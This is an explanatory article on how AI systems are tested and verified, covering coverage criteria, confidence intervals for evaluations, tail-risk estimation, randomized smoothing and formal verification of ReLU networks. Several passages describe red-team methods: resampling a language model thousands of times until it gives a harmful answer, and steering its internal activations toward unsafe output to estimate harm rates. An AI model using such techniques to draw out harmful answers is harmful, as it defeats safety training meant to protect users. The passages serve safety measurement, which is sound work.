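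The main experiment separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new inputs. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. On models of the same type as Llama 2, the misclassified texts raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points and the correctly classified ones raised it by 21.6. Across all the criteria and models, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new text, whether or not the model failed on it.

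NLC did not perform as well as its earlier results suggested. Adding failing texts lowered the score every time, because variance falls when new values lie close to the existing average. The second version of NLC avoids this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the tests. Neither version showed a statistically significant difference between failing and harmless texts.

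Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, the criteria correctly ranked a varied suite above suites made of altered copies. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that the older criteria give more credit for quantity than for diversity. Different set-ups may explain this, since Yuan and colleagues counted only coverage beyond what the training data had reached, and made their copies by adding noise to images. It is safer to use low coverage as a warning that a suite may be too narrow, because high coverage is poor evidence that few faults remain.

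Coverage can also help find failures. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts at random and found 1,589 that changed a model's answer. When they kept texts that increased any of three coverage criteria and altered them further, the number rose to 2,045. When they used neuron coverage alone, it rose only to 1,604. Part of the larger gain may come from the repeated alterations, since each one takes a text further from its original and makes it more likely that the right answer has changed too.

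Outside testers can't compute neuron coverage for models whose developers keep the weights private, which includes most of the strongest ones. None of these experiments involved agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An average of neuron outputs over an agent's text would not record which tools it used or in what order, so it could miss the difference between backing up a file before deleting it and trying to back it up afterward.

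## What a sample of tests can show

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, testers can draw tests at random from its real workload, for instance 500 of last month's customer requests, and apply ordinary statistics to the results. Even a varied test suite doesn't by itself provide that estimate.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system passes all n of its tests. If its true failure rate is p, each test has a probability of 1 − p of passing, and the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

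(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the system's failure rate is about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. If there is one failure in n tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests. The limit means that if the true rate were any higher, a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

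A test oracle that misses failures weakens the result further. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the limit on the failure rate after n clean tests rises to 3/(dn). Cho and colleagues' metamorphic tests flagged fewer than three in ten wrong answers. With an oracle that detects 30% of failures, three million clean tests would support only a limit of one failure in 300,000.

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of how quickly these numbers become impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Fortune (2016) reported that the United States had 32,028 road deaths in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles of driving a year, or one death per 94 million miles. By the 3/n rule,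 a fleet would therefore need about 280 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers, which is at the lower end of the report's range. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 9 billion miles at the human rate.

At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that had taken several years. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of completing 10 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive the required distance, and that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence. Developers can learn faster by counting more frequent events, such as minor collisions, but then they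 need evidence that fewer minor collisions mean fewer deaths.

### Error bars on a score

For many AI systems, testers expect some failures and want to know the rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual calculation for language models. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take 2,000 questions.

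Comparing two models requires more care because both scores are uncertain. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is 5 points either way. Miller recommends giving both models the same tasks and calculating the difference task by task, which removes some of the chance variation in task difficulty. If the correlation between the models' scores is 0.5, the margin shrinks to 3.5 points.

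The standard formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. When a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older alternative designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of benchmark results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the results.

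These calculations all assume that the tests are independent, that testers sample them as they would arise in real use, and that every test runs on the same version of the system. Each of these assumptions often fails in practice.

### Questions that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

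1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The variance of the score grows by this factor. If ρ is 0, grouping does no harm. If ρ is 1, each group is worth a single question.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school maths problem from a template. For a small maths model, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 questions, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only 51% of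 the time.

How much precision is lost when tasks are related depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project are only weakly correlated (ρ is around 0.04). Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from all 500.

Testers can correct for grouping after sampling by calculating clustered standard errors, which account for how results vary together within each group. Miller did this for DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. But this correction needs many groups. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the intervals never contained the true score, because a single project contains no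 information about how projects differ. When the intervals were instead widened using an estimate of ρ from the published results of ten earlier systems, they contained the true score 94–95% of the time.

Grouping also matters when no test fails. Suppose a self-driving car passes three million tests, made up of 1,000 variations on each of 3,000 traffic situations. If the variations on a situation always pass or fail together, the testers effectively have only 3,000 tests, and can claim a failure rate below one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

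### Run-to-run variation

A language model usually chooses each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely choices. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one, but *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs can still vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.

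Running each question several times reduces this source of error, but not the error that comes from having only a limited number of questions. If testers run each of n questions K times and average the results, the variance of the overall score is

(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n.

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. With 500 questions, the margin of error is 4.4 points with one run per question and 3.1 points with four, and more runs cannot bring it below 2.5 points. A tester who treated the 2,000 answers from four runs as independent would report a margin of 2.2 points, which is too small.

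Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, it would make the model always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. The variance between runs would disappear, but the variance between questions would triple to 1/4, so the margin would still be 4.4 points and extra runs could no longer reduce it. If users run the model at a higher temperature, the testers would also be measuring a different version from the one in use.

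The right margin also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs matters, so four runs of the 500 questions above give a margin of 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for generalized accuracy. The same results can therefore show that one model is clearly better than another on a benchmark but leave it uncertain which would do better on new questions of the same kind.

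NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. It can also reveal differences between tests with similar average scores. For example, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Repeating a question was less likely to change the result on the table problems, but results there varied more between questions.

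The International Network advises evaluators to run several trials per question, report the uncertainty, and calculate in advance how many questions they need to detect a difference of the size they care about. It also advises them to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise, they may choose settings that happen to suit the test questions, which would inflate the score in a way that confidence intervals don't reflect. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide on the same subject in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. Both guides are voluntary.

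### Changed versions, attackers and severe failures

A fix made after the two-millionth test creates a new version, so the count of clean tests normally starts again. Test results from one provider's service may also not apply to another's, even when both serve the same model. The International Network notes that the model's capabilities may differ materially between providers, for instance because some store its weights less precisely to save computing power.

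Random sampling gives little protection against people who choose their inputs. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a billion makes a model reveal private data. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss it, and the testers could correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. The reported result is valid for ordinary users, but it puts no limit on the failure rate for an attacker. A distribution shift can make a result misleading in a similar way without anyone intending it.

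An attacker can also ask the same question repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small language models, without the usual tricks for getting round safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose at random in the normal way and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, another open model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

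A grading model decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare grading errors could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the grader made more mistakes on Llama's style of answer.

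A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An AI agent might make a $1 mistake in one task out of 100 and a $10 million mistake in one task out of a million. The small mistakes would cost an average of one cent per task and the large ones $10, so the large ones would account for nearly all the cost. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about 100 small mistakes but would have a 99% chance of containing no large ones. Testers would measure the small mistakes accurately and learn almost nothing about the large ones.

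### Importance sampling

To measure a rare failure without millions of tests, testers can deliberately make it more common and then correct for having done so. The technique, importance sampling, predates language models. Angell and colleagues apply it by modifying a model so that it produces harmful answers more often. They draw k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the modified model and estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers as

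(1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ),

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the modified model gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose a request has only one possible harmful answer. The original model gives it once in 10,000 times, and the modified model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the modified model gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 100 answers from the modified model are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate for the original model. A sample of 100 answers from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

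To build the modified model, Angell and colleagues compare the original model's neuron outputs on safe and unsafe examples. They add the average difference to those outputs as the model writes, which pushes it towards unsafe answers. The estimate is most precise when the modified model's harmful answers resemble those the original would give. They therefore blend the two models' probabilities, or let the modified model write only the first few words and have the original finish. They select the best combination by searching on a tenth of the requests.

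For most of the 313 requests, 1,000 answers from the modified model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues report that their method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers and can use 500 to estimate rates of around one harmful answer in 10,000. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 500 from the original model.

The main danger is a kind of failure that the modification doesn't make more common. Suppose the original model also has a second harmful answer, which it gives nine times in 10,000, but the modified model gives it only once in a million. The original model's true rate of harm is then ten in 10,000, but nearly every set of 100 answers from the modified model will miss the second answer and produce an estimate of about one in 10,000. The formula is still correct on average, because the second answer receives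 a very large weight in the rare sets that include it. But a tester who repeated the estimate several times would get similar figures each time and could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but that many samples can't confirm rates much below one in 10,000.

Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They use the estimates for a set of requests to predict average and worst-case risk on new ones. This again requires the new requests to resemble those in the set. Like neuron coverage, this version of the method needs access to the model's internals.

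### Randomized smoothing

For classifiers, sampling can support a guarantee that changing a given input by less than a stated amount will not alter its classification, even when an attacker chooses the change. Researchers call this property local robustness. Randomized smoothing achieves it by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the method and its drawbacks.

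The noise is Gaussian, meaning that the system shifts each number in the image by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the top answer, say "dog", to a noisy copy. If someone alters the photograph by a distance r, the probability of "dog" is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The answer can't change while this probability is above one half, which is the case as long as

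r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula can be explained geometrically. The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the photograph, and 90% of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier labels "dog". Altering the photograph moves the whole cloud, and some of it may leave that region. The region loses its share of the cloud fastest if it has a flat edge perpendicular to the cloud's movement. An edge with 90% of the cloud behind it is 0.64 from the cloud's centre, so "dog" keeps its majority until the photograph has moved at least that far. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for a region of any shape and requires no knowledge of the classifier's weights.

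The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows someone to change a single number by up to 0.64 if nothing else changes. If they spread the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each number can change by only 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 256-step scale. Rotating the photograph slightly or dimming it would often exceed the radius, and the guarantee would not apply.

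The system has to estimate p from a sample. In a typical set-up in Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiments, 50 noisy copies determine the top answer and another 1,950 provide a lower limit on its probability. If 1,780 of the 1,950 copies come out as "dog", the observed share is 91.3% and the 95% lower limit is just over 90%, so the guarantee for a radius of 0.64 holds with 95% confidence. Even if all 1,950 copies came out as "dog", the 3/n rule would allow other answers a probability of up to 0.15%, which limits the radius to about 1.5. Ten times as many copies would raise this only to 1.8.

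Unlike a random sample of user requests, smoothing can give a guarantee against attackers, because the system generates the random noise itself. The draws are independent and come from a known distribution, whatever input the attacker sends. The attacker must not be able to predict the noise, so the system has to draw new noise for each query.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its answer after a tiny alteration. The guarantee is also only that the smoothed classifier's answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14, with a certified accuracy of 56%. Researchers normally count an image towards certified accuracy only if its answer is certified and correct, which would mean that about one image in seven had a wrong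 answer that was guaranteed not to change.

Running the network 2,000 times per image takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a check that takes less, which they calibrate with a form of conformal prediction, a method for controlling average error rates. It needs one run for the certificate, in addition to the 50 for the answer, and certified 56% of images. However, its guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will pass the check even though an attacker has changed their answer, but the error rate could be higher for a particular image or kind of image.

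Smoothing is harder to apply to language models. Researchers have adapted it by hiding random words instead of adding noise to pixels. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that these methods need several runs per prompt and apply mostly to classification. The smoothed model's accuracy also depends on how well the original model handles prompts with words hidden.

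### Proven lower bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and these probabilities determine the exact probability of any particular answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) uses this to prove lower bounds on the probability that a model will answer a given prompt harmfully.

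Their method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. If a harmful answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the model will write it with a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. This is a lower bound on the total probability of harm. Finding another harmful answer, with a probability of 0.0004, raises the bound to 0.0014. A search program chooses which branches to explore by using signs inside the model that harmful text is likely to follow. If these signs are misleading, the program finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower, but it is still true. A confidence limit from sampling, by contrast, can be wrong.

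The method proves a lower bound on how unsafe a model is. It can't prove that a model is safe, because a very low bound may only mean that the search missed most of the harmful answers. The upper limits that Nazeri and colleagues report come from ordinary sampling and hold with 95% confidence.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-4 on a handful of fixed prompts, which asked for the ingredients of an explosive, ways to rob a bank or software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. In most experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. This is a crude test oracle. For example, one bank-robbery list includes "gun", so a refusal that mentioned a gun would count as harmful.

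The lower bounds were very loose. The highest was about 1.3 in a million, and many were below one in a billion. If a million people a day sent the prompt with the highest bound, under the same settings, the model would give at least one harmful answer a day on average. The results also include bounds such as 10⁻³⁴, which have no practical significance. Where sampling found no harmful answers, its upper limits ranged from 4% to 28%, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the lower bound and the upper limit. The upper limits were high because each method could generate only 1,000 tokens per setting, which, by the formula for the limits, allowed about 10 to 95 sampled answers. A larger sample would have lowered the limits with little extra computation.

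In one experiment, sampling did far better than a search for harmful answers at showing that a model was unsafe. About 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to the Wi-Fi prompt were harmful by the word list, and the 95% lower confidence limit was 2.7%. The search proved a lower bound of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, probably because the harm was spread over a huge number of differently worded answers, each with a tiny probability, and the search could add up only a few of them.

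Proving a useful upper bound in the same way would be even harder. The search would have to find harmless answers instead and add up their probabilities. To prove that the rate of harm for a single prompt is below one in a million, those probabilities would have to total more than 99.9999%.

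## Proving a property for every input

A formal verifier covers every input in a set by calculating with the whole set at once, instead of running the system on one input after another. Take a network f, a set of inputs C, and a function h(x) that is positive exactly when the output f(x) is acceptable. The verifier has to decide whether

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same problem with a condition P on the inputs and Q on the outputs, much as ISO/IEC's draft does. C is then the set of inputs that meet P, and h measures the margin by which the output meets Q. For local robustness, C contains every image within a stated distance of a photograph of a dog, and h is the score for "dog" minus the highest score for any other label. For the collision-avoidance property in the first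 section, C contains the close head-on encounters. The collision-avoidance networks give the best advice the lowest score, so h is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other scores.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can report that the property is proved, produce a counterexample, or report "unknown", for instance because it ran out of time. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one eventually proves every true property it can express.

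Soundness and completeness are independent requirements, as two useless verifiers show. A verifier that always outputs "unknown" is sound but not complete. One that always outputs "proved" is complete, because it reports every true property as proved, but not sound, because it also reports every false property as proved.

A reported proof is only worth having if the verifier is sound. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier can still output "unknown" on most problems if the engineer stops it after two minutes. Developers often use "complete" in a slightly stronger sense, which also requires the tool to find a counterexample to every false property. For example, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a French verifier, as complete for ReLU networks because it always returns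 true or false given enough time.

Some tools deliberately give up soundness. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for worse ones, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. These are test results, which its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

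### Bounding the output

One small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons whose outputs it adds:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property is that y stays below 2.5, so h(x) = 2.5 − y. It holds because the largest possible output is 2, but the verifier has to prove this.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. The first neuron outputs 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence on x₂, so it adds two maxima that can't occur together.

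A linear relaxation keeps the connection. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1. Applying it to both neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels out, and the bound is lower than 4 but still above 2.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, the line allows each neuron to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1. An engineer who treated this point as a counterexample would report a false failure.

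In a deeper network, the verifier puts one line above each ReLU and another below it. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's outputs with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's outputs, until the bound on the final output depends only on the inputs. This method, called linear bound propagation, needs only a few large matrix multiplications per layer, which graphics processors do very quickly.

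Both methods are examples of abstract interpretation, which takes a simple shape containing all the inputs, passes it through a program, and gets a shape containing all the outputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that accuracy depends heavily on the kind of shape. Interval methods use boxes, while PyRAT and several other tools use zonotopes. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so it also records when two quantities depend on the same input. In the small network, a zonotope replaces ReLU(z) with 0.5z + 0.5, plus or minus 0.5. Adding the two neurons gives x₁ + 1, plus or minus 1, so the upper bound is again 3.

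These methods are sound because they only ever enlarge the set of possible outputs. They are not complete, as the failure to prove y < 2.5 shows. Errors can also build up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that the techniques can make "stupid mistakes" when they enlarge the set too much, but adds that they work well in practice.

### Splitting into cases

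When a bound is too weak, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. The useful places to divide a ReLU network are the points where neurons switch on or off, because the neuron is exactly linear on either side and needs no approximation.

| Case | Bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 | 2 |
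| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

The verifier first splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative or zero, the first neuron outputs 0 and the bound drops to 2, which proves the property for that case. If the sum is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both new cases have a bound of 2. The three cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved that y never exceeds 2.

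Once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is linear within each case, and a standard algorithm can find its exact maximum there. The number of cases is finite, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. But n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Branch and bound is practical only because good bounds settle most cases early, as happened above when the verifier didn't have to split the first case further.

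Many neurons need no split. If x₁ lay between 0.5 and 1, and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums would always be positive. The neurons would then be stable, which means they never switch within the input set, and y would equal 2x₁ exactly. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how many neurons are unstable, and a larger input set usually makes more neurons unstable.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero lowers the linear bound on y from 3 to about 2.67 in each half, so this proof would need more splits. Input splitting works well for networks with five inputs but badly for networks that take images with thousands of pixels.

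The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The α stands for adjustable slopes. Any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 lies on or below ReLU, and the tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. The β stands for multipliers used to add each case's constraints to the bound. For example, if x₁ + x₂ is at least zero in some case, adding any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid, and the right multiple can lower the bound's maximum over the whole box of inputs. The tool can therefore use these constraints without running a slower optimisation program on each case.

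### Mixed-integer programming and Reluplex

Engineers can also hand the splitting to general optimisation software. Mixed-integer programming finds the largest value of a linear expression when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a switch, d, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. In the small network, a neuron with input z and output a has the constraints

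a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z + 2(1 − d), a ≤ 2d.

If d is 1, these constraints force a to equal z, and if d is 0, they force a to be 0. A solver normally begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints gives 2a ≤ z + 2, which is the line from the linear relaxation. The solver's first answer for the maximum of y is therefore 3. It then requires the switches to be whole numbers, which is the same case split as before, and reaches 2. α,β-CROWN uses this method on smaller networks, after calculating tight bounds for each neuron.

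*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tries to delay the splitting for as long as possible. It searches for a counterexample to the property using a method based on simplex, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear constraints. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the neuron's activation function.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and proceeds as follows:

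1. It raises the network's output to 0.5, as the question requires.
2. It raises a hidden neuron's output to 0.5 so that the sum is right again.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU function, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. It raises the network's input to 0.5 to match.
5. A second hidden neuron receives the negative of the network's input, so Reluplex lowers that neuron's input to −0.5. The neuron's output stays at 0, and all the constraints now hold.

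It found the answer without splitting on any neuron. In their experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

While it searches, Reluplex also tightens the range of each variable. The rules for doing this are enough to prove the property of the two-neuron network. Suppose y were at least 2.5. Neither neuron can output more than 2, so each would have to contribute at least 0.5. Both neurons would then be on, and y would equal 2x₁, so x₁ would have to be at least 1.25, which is outside its range. No counterexample exists, and the proof needed no splits. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the state of all the others.

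"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi answered three. Gurobi was quick when it didn't have to split the problem into cases and ran out of time whenever it did. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

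They also state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For a problem of this kind, it is easy to check a proposed solution, here a counterexample, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. The reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Let 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if none is. By combining many such pieces, one can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if some input solves the whole puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

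A worst-case result doesn't mean that useful networks are hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with 2 to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them within the time limit.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. They trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these need less than 3 megabytes.

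Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes in five readings about the two aircraft. Like the collision-avoidance network in the first section, it scores the possible advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks because which one is used depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these were a random sample and none had ended in failure, the 3/n rule would only support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 500,000. Katz and colleagues instead tried to prove ten properties. Property 3, for instance, is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

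The same ten properties are still a standard benchmark. The competition's results list tasks by number only, but their order and outcomes match the 2017 properties, which gives this comparison:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 networks proved in 110 hours in total, 4 unfinished | All 45 proved, each in under 3 seconds |
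| 5: if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 7: if the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | Unfinished | Counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| 8: as in 7, but after the advice "weak left", the network advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 11 hours | Counterexample in 1.4 seconds |

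The longest proof that Reluplex finished, for property 6, took 50 hours, compared with about 10 seconds for PyRAT. Some of the speedup comes from newer hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Reluplex timed out on property 7 in 2017, and that property was false, so a timeout can't be treated as weak proof that a property holds.

A counterexample can also result from a fault in the property rather than in the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

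Properties 3 and 4 originally applied to 42 of the 45 networks, and Reluplex proved both for all 42. The competition checks them on all 45 and finds counterexamples in three. These must be the three that the original properties left out, unless one of the proofs is wrong, so whether property 3 holds depends on which networks are included.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The organisers ranked 13 tools from 11 teams, up from seven tools in 2025.

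A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100, the others get a proportional score, and a tool's final score is the sum across benchmarks. The highest possible total was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
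| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
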